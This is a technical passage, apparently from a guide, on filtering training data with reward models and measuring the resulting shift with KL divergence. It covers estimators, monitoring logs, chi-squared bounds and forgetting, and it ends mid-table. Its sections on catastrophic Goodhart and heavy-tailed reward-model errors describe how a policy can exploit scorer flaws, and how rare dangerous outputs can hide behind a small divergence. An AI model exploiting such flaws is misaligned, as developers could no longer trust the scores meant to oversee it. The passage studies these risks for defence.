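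Huang and colleagues compared this rule with best-of-N selection at N = 8,192. The figures are percentage changes in a small model's accuracy on grade-school math, relative to a single completion.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
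| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Soft selection prevented a clear loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours soft selection, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192. Best-of-N selection with the OASST model improved accuracy at smaller N before accuracy declined, so capping N would have avoided much of the loss.

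Capping N is the simplest remedy, and it also saves computation. To choose the cap, a developer can draw a large pool of completions for a small set of prompts and have careful graders rate the high scorers. As with coverage, one pool is enough to estimate the result at every smaller N. In a pool of 64, the top scorer would be selected from a random group of 16 with probability 16/64, or 25%, and the runner-up with probability (48/64) · (16/63), or 19%. Weighting each completion's rating by its chance of being selected gives the expected quality at N = 16. The selected completion is one of the 12 highest scorers 98% of the time, so the graders can skip most of the pool. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used this kind of estimate for their curves.

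Another option is to reject the whole group when even its winner isn't good enough. This requires scores with a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, provide one by letting the labeller reject both completions in a comparison, so that a positive score means "acceptable". They had a small model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210.

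Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. They collect scores from prompts on which the source policy almost always fails, and set the threshold so that the best of N completions is as likely to pass as a single completion is to score above zero. For example, if 98% of single completions on these prompts score below zero, the best of 16 must score above the 99.87th percentile to pass. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 at N = 16 and 0.75 at N = 32.

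The procedure draws 16 completions and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise, it draws 16 more and applies the higher threshold. In a small experiment by Rho and Lee, this cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. They designed the method for answering users, but it may suit data filtering even better, because a developer who rejects a group loses one training example instead of leaving a user without an answer.

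When filtering with a verifier, a developer can require at least two samples to pass before a prompt enters the filtered set. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the source policy generates 16 samples per prompt. A prompt that the policy can never answer correctly gets at least one pass 28% of the time, but at least two only 4% of the time. The rule also excludes some useful data. A prompt that the policy answers correctly one time in ten would enter the set 58% of the time instead of 87%.

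## How is the shift from the source policy measured with KL divergence?

Reward filtering shifts the data away from the source policy, and training on that data then shifts the model. KL divergence can measure each shift separately. A developer can usually calculate the data's shift from the selection rule before training starts. The model's shift also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so the developer has to measure it on samples.

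### The shift of best-of-N data

For a given prompt, a completion's rank u is the share of the source policy's output that scores no higher than it does. A random completion's rank is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of N completions ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The density of the best completion's rank is the derivative of this probability, N·u^(N−1).

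The source policy's own density is 1 at every rank, so N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies a completion's probability. With N = 16, a completion at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected completions. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so

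KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula does not depend on the reward model, so at the same N, an accurate reward model and a poor one shift the data equally far from the source policy, but in different directions.

The derivation assumes that no two completions tie and that no single completion has a noticeable share of the probability. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N selection picks the better output unless all N draws are the worse one, so the better output's probability rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/2^N. Because that probability can never more than double, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

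| N | Formula (nats) | True value, two equally likely outputs | Improved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As long as scores don't tie, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1) times the chance that two draws are identical. For answers of several hundred tokens, that chance is usually tiny. If it is one in 100,000, the error at N = 16 is below 0.005 nats. The error can be larger for short answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts such as a question about the capital of France, and found the formula clearly too high by the time N reached 20.

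Ties have the same effect as repeated outputs. If the score is only pass or fail and selection picks at random among the passes, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the pass rate, even if no two completions are alike. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof of the upper bound that allows for ties. The proof also shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each score belongs to only one completion.

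The improved estimate in the table uses ε, the source policy's probability of the selected completion:

(1 − ε)^N · [ln N + (N − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε].

The weight (1 − ε)^N is the chance that N new draws would not include this completion. When ε is far below 1/N, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the ordinary formula. When ε is far above 1/N, the estimate is close to ln(1/ε), the most that selection could shift the data if it always chose this completion. A developer computes ε from the summed log-probabilities of the completion's tokens, then averages the estimate over many selected completions.

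The average never exceeds the ordinary formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that it also never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no counterexample. The estimate can be noisy when the winner varies between common and rare completions.

Best-of-N selection can shift the data only in steps, from 0.19 nats at N = 2 to 0.43 at N = 3 and 0.64 at N = 4. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) allows finer control by picking one of the N completions at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-N selection, a very large one gives a random draw, and intermediate values give every divergence between those two extremes. With scores between 0 and 1, λ = 0.5 and N = 16, the result is within 0.09 nats of the distribution that has the highest possible average score for its divergence.

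### Threshold filters and the prompt mix

Suppose a filter accepts a share a of the source policy's completions to a prompt. The accepted completions keep their relative proportions, and the probability of each one grows by a factor of 1/a. The log-ratio is the same for all of them, so

KL = ln(1/a) = −ln a.

Keeping the top 10% therefore gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10 selection, although both need about ten draws for each completion they keep. The threshold is stricter because the best of ten draws falls outside the top 10% about 35% of the time. Beirami and colleagues compare the two rules by how often a selected completion outscores a random one from the source policy. This rate is 1 − a/2 for a threshold that keeps the top fraction a, and N/(N + 1) for best-of-N selection, which gives 95% and 91% in this example. But a threshold with a divergence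 of 1.40 nats keeps the top 25%, and its rate is only 88%. Best-of-N selection therefore has the higher rate at a given divergence, even though the threshold has the higher rate for a given number of draws.

On a hard prompt, a developer may not have enough draws to estimate a. If the source policy generates completions until one passes, and the T-th is the first to do so, then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

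is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/a), as Beirami and colleagues prove. It is 0 when the first completion passes and 2.83 when the tenth does. A single estimate is very noisy, so it is useful mainly as an average over many prompts.

A threshold also changes how often each prompt appears in the data. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two effects:

total KL = KL of the prompt mix + average KL of the completions within each prompt,

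where the average uses the new prompt mix. In the invented example with three prompts and four completions each, a threshold of 1.0 kept all four completions for prompt A, two for B and none for C. If we treat those twelve completions as the whole of the source distribution, half of it passes and the total is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Prompt A's share of the data rises from one third to two thirds, B's stays at one third, and C's falls to zero. This accounts for (2/3) · ln 2, or 0.46 nats. The other 0.23 nats come from selection within prompt B.

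Keeping the completions with the three highest scores in the whole table gives a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of which 1.10 comes from the change in the prompt mix. Keeping only the highest-scoring completion for each prompt leaves the prompt mix unchanged, so all of the divergence comes from the completions.

Researchers normally report the average divergence over a fixed set of prompts, which leaves out the prompt term and makes it easy to overlook. A developer who filters with a threshold or a verifier should therefore also count the kept completions by topic and difficulty.

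### Measuring the trained model

If training fitted the filtered distribution perfectly, the model's divergence from the source policy would equal that of the data. Lambert shows that the supervised loss equals the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the model, plus a constant that training can't change, so reducing the loss moves the model towards the filtered distribution. But a short training run leaves the model closer to the source policy than the data is, and repeated passes over a small dataset can move it further away as it memorises particular completions.

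To measure the model's divergence from the source policy:

1. Choose a fixed set of held-out prompts.
2. Sample completions from the trained model at temperature 1, without restricting the choice of tokens.
3. Run the trained model and the source policy over those exact tokens, and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
4. For each completion, add up the trained model's log-probabilities and subtract the source policy's total.
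5. Average the result over completions. Then divide the sum over all completions by the total number of tokens.

Step 5 gives the divergence per completion and per token, and both figures are useful. A divergence of 6 nats per completion is 0.02 nats per token if completions average 300 tokens. If the model starts to write longer answers, the figure per completion can rise while the figure per token stays the same. A reported value is hard to interpret without its unit. For example, the 0.007 nats that Rao and colleagues measured would be about 2 nats per 300-token completion if it were a value per token.

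The number of completions needed depends on the size of the divergence. When the log-ratio is roughly normal, its variance is twice the KL divergence, because the probability ratio of old to new must average 1. With 800 completions and a true KL divergence of 1.6 nats, the standard error is therefore about 0.06 nats. With 100 completions and a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard error is 0.01 nats, and the estimate is negative about 30% of the time.

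The completions in step 2 must come from the trained model. PyTorch's documentation for one of these estimators, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that on tokens from any other source it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Reusing the filtered set is therefore a mistake, although the average log-ratio on freshly selected completions does have a meaning of its own. It equals

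KL(filtered ‖ source) − KL(filtered ‖ model),

or the part of the shift in the data that the model has learned. For best-of-16 selection it can't exceed 1.84 nats, apart from sampling error. A higher value on the training completions themselves suggests memorisation.

### Choosing an estimator

Let q be the trained model's probability of a completion and p the source policy's. The procedure above averages ln(q/p), an estimator called k1. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) popularised two alternatives, k2 and k3. The next table compares all three on the earlier example, where filtering raised the share of good answers from 20% to 60% and the true divergence is 0.38 nats.

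| Estimator | Value for one sample | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(q/p) | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| k2 | ½ · (ln(q/p))² | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| k3 | p/q − 1 + ln(q/p) | 0.38 | 0.06 |

k1 is unbiased but noisy, and individual values can be negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased. k3 looks best here because p/q averages 1 over samples from the trained model, so adding p/q − 1 cancels much of the noise without changing the average.

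k3 loses its advantage over k1 when the trained model has almost stopped writing something that the source policy wrote often, which is the purpose of filtering. Suppose the source policy gives two outputs equal probability, and training reduces the probability of one to 1 in 1,000. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, while k3 is 0.19 for the common output and 493 for the rare one. In 90% of samples of 100 outputs from the trained model, the rare output never appears, so the k3 estimate is 0.19, while the k1 estimate is 0.69.

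If the new distribution excludes some completions entirely, the k3 estimator is biased no matter how many samples are used. For a filter that keeps the top 10%, p/q is 0.1 for every accepted completion, so k3 always gives 1.40 nats instead of the correct 2.30.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found this problem in a real model. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 completions for each of 512 prompts. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the estimates when each uses one or ten completions per prompt.

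| Estimator | 1 completion per prompt | 10 completions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact next-token divergence | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 was both too low and far noisier than k1. Its extreme values came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained one rarely. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but too few of those rare reviews in the sample would produce the same shortfall.

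Their own estimator, in the last row, still samples completions, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. The sum over positions is unbiased, never negative, and at most as variable as k1. It needs roughly half as many completions for the same precision. Both models compute these distributions anyway, so the estimator mainly requires extra memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces this memory use by computing the exact sum for only the k most likely tokens and adding a sampled correction for the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

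PyTorch's built-in function for the exact KL divergence is easy to misuse. Lambert's sample code passes it two sets of log-probabilities, but by default the function treats its second argument as ordinary probabilities. Setting `log_target=True` fixes this.

Much of the recent debate about estimators concerns training with a KL penalty, where an estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They summed per-token estimates, which makes extreme values of k3 less likely than using one ratio for the whole completion.

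| Estimator | Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | subtracted from the reward | unbiased | stable |
| k1 | added to the loss | biased (zero on average) | unstable in some runs |
| k3 | subtracted from the reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 | added to the loss, as in GRPO | biased | stable |

The models trained with the unbiased gradient also performed better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that k3 made training unstable when applied to whole completions, because its exponential magnifies errors in the estimated log-probabilities. In its experiments, k2 worked better; it is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average. These results don't apply to monitoring, where k1 is a safe default and the exact next-token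 divergence is better if memory allows.

### Direction and sampling settings

All the figures so far measure the divergence of the new distribution from the source policy, a direction that the reinforcement-learning literature calls the reverse KL. In the opposite direction, Mroueh gives an upper bound of N − 1 − ln N for best-of-N selection. At N = 16 this is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for the reverse KL, and at N = 64 it is 58.8, compared with 3.17. For a threshold filter, the opposite direction is infinite because the filter gives zero probability to some completions that the source policy writes. A report should therefore state which model generated the samples.

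Mismatched sampling settings can cause errors that look like real shifts. Suppose the generation software records the trained model's log-probabilities at temperature 0.7, and the developer computes the source policy's at temperature 1. Even if the two models are identical, each token choice with probabilities of 80% and 20% adds about 0.02 nats to the measured divergence. A completion with 300 such choices would show a divergence of about 6.5 nats between a model and itself. Using 0.7 for both models is valid, but the result is a different quantity from the divergence at temperature 1.

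If the developer draws completions at temperature 0.7, the best-of-N formula gives the filtered data's shift from the source policy at temperature 0.7. It doesn't include the shift caused by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

Restricting which tokens can be sampled can make the KL estimate negative. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes this for top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens. Suppose the source policy gives its top token 90% and the trained model gives it 60%, and both give the remainder to the same second token. The true divergence is 0.31 nats. With k = 1, the model always chooses the top token, so every sample gives ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. The example settings in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* avoid this by turning off top-k sampling, as well as top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens based on their total probability. Dong and colleagues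 kept the library's default generation settings for their PPO runs because KL estimation seemed to fail with more complicated ones.

Both models must also receive the same prompt, including any system instructions and the chat template's turn markers. If the trained model generates completions with a new template and the source policy scores them with the old one, the KL estimate includes the effect of the template change as well as the effect of training. Converting completions to text and back can change how they split into tokens, so it is safer to store the original tokens.

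### RAFT's test of a KL penalty

Dong and colleagues' optional KL penalty ranks completions by

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the current model, π₀ is the initial one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the first round the two models are identical, so the penalty does nothing.

In later rounds, the KL penalty matters only if it changes which completion ranks first. Suppose one completion has a reward of 2.4 and a log-ratio of 12 nats, and another has a reward of 2.1 and a log-ratio of 4 nats. The penalised score is the reward minus β times the log-ratio. With β = 0.01, the scores are 2.28 and 2.06, so the first completion still ranks first. With β = 0.1, they are 1.2 and 1.7, so the second does.

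Dong and colleagues tested four values of β with eight samples per prompt at temperature 1.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human-preferred responses, so lower is better.

| β | Final reward | Perplexity | Two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 110,759 |
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 117,588 |
| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 114,788 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 117,263 |
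| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 114,647 |

A larger β kept the model closer to its starting point, but the strongest penalty reduced the improvement in reward by about 8%. Most of that loss occurred by β = 0.01. Perplexity and variety barely changed. In the PPO runs, by contrast, halving the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05 raised perplexity from 4.16 to 4.47. RAFT may have depended less on the penalty because best-of-8 selection can only choose among completions that the current model writes.

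The test doesn't show whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation, because the same model that selected the data also measures the reward. If the penalty had kept out completions that exploit that model's flaws, the measured reward would also have fallen. The penalty requires an extra pass over every candidate with both models, so measuring the divergence is probably enough for one round or a few short ones.

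### A monitoring log for one run

The first entry in the log should compare the source policy with itself, using the full procedure. If the result differs from zero by more than a tiny rounding error, the settings don't match. The developer then records the selection rule, the expected shift of the data, the number of completions kept per prompt group and their average length. During training, it is enough to measure the divergence about every hundred steps and at the end of each pass over the data. Lambert notes that researchers watch the divergence closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

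| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero before training | different temperatures or templates | rerun with identical settings |
| Several standard errors below zero | restricted token choice | turn off top-k and top-p sampling |
| Up per completion, flat per token | longer completions | compare lengths with the filtered set |
| Sharp jump concentrated in a few tokens | formatting or stopping error | list the tokens with the largest log-ratios |
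| Jump in one prompt group | changed prompt mix or a flaw in the scorer | read selected completions from that group |

The next table shows an invented log of a run with best-of-16 selection, where the expected shift of the data is 1.84 nats. At each checkpoint, the model writes four completions to each of 200 held-out prompts. The last column gives the average log-ratio on newly selected completions from the source policy, which shows how much of the 1.84 nats the model has learned.

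| Checkpoint | Nats per completion | Nats per token | Average length (tokens) | Log-ratio on selected completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 300 | 0.0 |
| Step 100 | 0.5 | 0.0017 | 302 | 0.6 |
| Step 200 | 1.1 | 0.0036 | 305 | 1.0 |
| Step 300, end of first pass | 1.6 | 0.0052 | 308 | 1.2 |
| Step 400 | 5.9 | 0.0130 | 455 | 0.9 |

The run looks healthy up to step 300. The divergence rises steadily, completion length hardly changes, and the model has learned about two thirds of the shift in the data. At step 400, the divergence per completion more than triples. Longer completions explain only part of this jump, because 455 tokens at the previous rate per token would give only 2.4 nats. The value in the last column also falls, so the model fits good completions less well than at step 300.

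The filtered completions average 315 tokens, so the model can't have learned the new length from typical examples. Sorting the samples by log-ratio shows that one in five repeats a phrase until it reaches the 1,024-token limit. The rest average 313 tokens and diverge by about 1.7 nats, almost the same as before. Before starting a second pass, the developer should go back to the checkpoint from step 300 and check whether the training data still includes the token that ends each completion.

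## What can go wrong while the KL divergence stays small?

Suppose a source policy gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and training raises that to 1 in 100 while changing nothing else. The KL divergence of the trained model from the source policy is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats.

Best-of-2 selection, the mildest form of best-of-N, shifts the data about five times as far. A KL estimate from 800 completions would have a standard error of about 0.016 nats here, so a developer could easily miss the change.

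The increase in dangerous advice adds little to the KL divergence because its log-ratio, though large at 4.6 nats, is weighted by the 1% of responses that contain it. Averaging over prompts dilutes changes in the same way, so a shift of 5 nats on 1% of the prompts adds only 0.05 nats to the average.

KL divergence also measures how far a distribution moved, regardless of whether the answers got better. If half of a model's answers are right, raising that share to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and so does lowering it to 40%.

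### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward model only if very large errors are rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

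They prove that if the scores of the source policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average score you like within any KL budget, however small. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Each of those responses scores at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(score > t)).

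With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, and c = 1. The last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL divergence if the scores were normal with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold t | Share above t, before | Share above t, after | KL (nats) | Gain in score | Largest gain, normal scores |
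|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 1.48 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.50 | 0.05 |

A larger c gives a larger gain. If 1 in 100,000 responses scores above a million, the average score rises by 15, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

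If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is this small, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing a KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Independence matters as much as light tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among completions of middling quality. Very strict selection then picks almost only those completions. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

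The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. A single round of filtering can't produce the extreme ones, because best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of any completion by at most N. Raising a flaw's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would require an N of about 100, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. Heavy-tailed errors can still make a very strict filter's output fall back to average quality, but only at a large KL divergence, which gives the developer a warning.

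### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat were close to normally distributed. The distribution of its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous, but a sensible source policy would not generate random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 reveals little about flaws much rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart is the opposite pattern, a large gain in reward with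 a small KL divergence, although a stronger search might find a worse sequence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the scores heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each one to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty. The training score generally kept rising, while the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL but can penalise large probability ratios more heavily, gave steadier results.

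Their transformation never changes which of two completions scores higher, so it would not affect best-of-N filtering. They also prove that if the score distribution has a tail that is heavy but thinner than a power law, the average score under best-of-N selection grows no faster than a power of ln N. Heavy-tailed scores therefore seem less dangerous for filtered data than for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

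### Comparing KL values across methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. In their experiments, both the rise and the decline in gold score took far more KL with PPO than with best-of-N selection. KL grows roughly with ln N under best-of-N selection, whereas under PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

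Part of the reason is that a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose a source policy uses two equally good greetings half the time each, and training makes it use one of them 99% of the time. The resulting KL divergence is 0.64 nats, the same as for best-of-4 selection. With a perfect reward model, best-of-4 selection improves quality by about one standard deviation, while the change in greeting doesn't improve it at all. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, as in the example of dangerous advice.

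The reward model's own score was a better scale than KL divergence for comparing PPO with best-of-N selection. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against it, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO began with a larger gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, and later reached a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that PPO reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

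A KL limit from a published PPO run is therefore a poor guide for training on filtered data. An earlier run with the same selection rule, prompts and training settings is a better guide.

### Chi-squared divergence

Some of these problems come from the logarithm, which makes a very large probability ratio count for little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 ).

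In the dangerous-advice example it is 0.98, while the KL divergence is 0.036. In the heavy-tailed example it rises from about 10 in the first row to 10,000 in the last, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how χ² limits the damage from a flawed score. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from the source policy's averages, and let r be their correlation, as in the normal model of selection. Subtracting r times the quality from the score leaves an error with mean zero and variance 1 − r² over the source policy's completions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new distribution can raise this error's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Therefore

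gain in quality ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The argument requires finite variance but no particular tail shape, and it allows errors to depend on quality. With KL divergence, finite variance alone does not give the same guarantee.

For best-of-N selection, χ² equals N²/(2N − 1) − 1. The next table applies the bound to a reward model with r = 0.71, which corresponds to 75% pairwise accuracy under the normal model.

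| N | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed quality gain | Gain under the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | −0.20 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | −2.28 | 1.66 |

At N = 4, the selected completions must be better than average whatever form the errors take, but by N = 16 the correlation alone no longer rules out that they are worse than average. The bound is a worst case and most reward models will do much better, but it shows why a good correlation on ordinary completions isn't enough to justify a large N.

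The evidence that a χ² penalty works better than a KL penalty in language-model training is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less (0.07).

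χ² is free to calculate for data with a known selection rule, but estimating it for a trained model can be very expensive. If the log-ratio is roughly normal and the KL divergence is 1.6 nats, a χ² estimate with a 10% standard error takes about 2,500 completions. At 6 nats, it takes about 16 million, compared with about 33 for an equally precise KL estimate. A smaller sample usually misses the rare responses with the largest ratios, so the estimate comes out too low.

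When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the original policy's choices at each step, yet the patient's glucose left the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation. These frequencies have no simple formula, so the researchers train an extra network to tell the two policies' situations apart and derive the divergence from its output.

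### KL divergence and forgetting

KL divergence does seem to be informative about forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with supervised training and others with GRPO without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting than supervised training.

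In a small experiment to find out why, a network learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. Any answer with the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct, so many different solutions were equally accurate. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained at most 58%. Supervised training on labels designed to be fully accurate with the smallest possible KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

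The 96% figure applies only to this small network, although Lambert cites it without saying so. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the divergence of the source policy from the trained model, which is the reverse of the direction usually used in monitoring. The usual direction explained 93% for the small network.

The theory is encouraging for verified data because the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the source policy of any distribution whose completions always pass the verifier. In an experiment on science questions, a method that continually sampled from the current model and learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO.

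Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, tasks and training methods. Each cell below gives the KL divergence, in the same direction as in *RL's Razor*, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | GRPO | Own filtered completions | A larger model's filtered completions |
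|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 4.1; 0.3 | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 0.4; 0.5 | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 70.6; −0.6 | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |

Within each row, GRPO has the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of filtered data, the one with the lower divergence causes more forgetting. Between rows, the size of the divergence is a poor guide to forgetting. Qwen lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6.

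The middle column also shows that filtering a model's own completions doesn't prevent forgetting, even though no data that always passes the filter could be closer to the source policy. Training can move the model much further from the source policy than the filtered data is. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task. Generating fresh completions before each training pass removed most of the forgetting.

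Other results are mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models became less safe and less helpful as their divergence grew during training on grade-school mathematics. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another. These correlations are based on only six runs per combination. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that damage to the model's internal circuits may explain some of the forgetting that KL divergence doesn't.

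KL divergence can also be useful for monitoring forgetting even when penalizing it does little to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most of their tests, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for image tasks. A jump in KL divergence is therefore a good reason to test old abilities, but testing is still necessary when the divergence is low.

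### Checks to use alongside KL divergence

Six checks cover most of the problems that the KL divergence doesn't detect. The examples in the table are invented, and each KL value holds only if nothing else about the responses changes.

| Check | Failure it detects | Example | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
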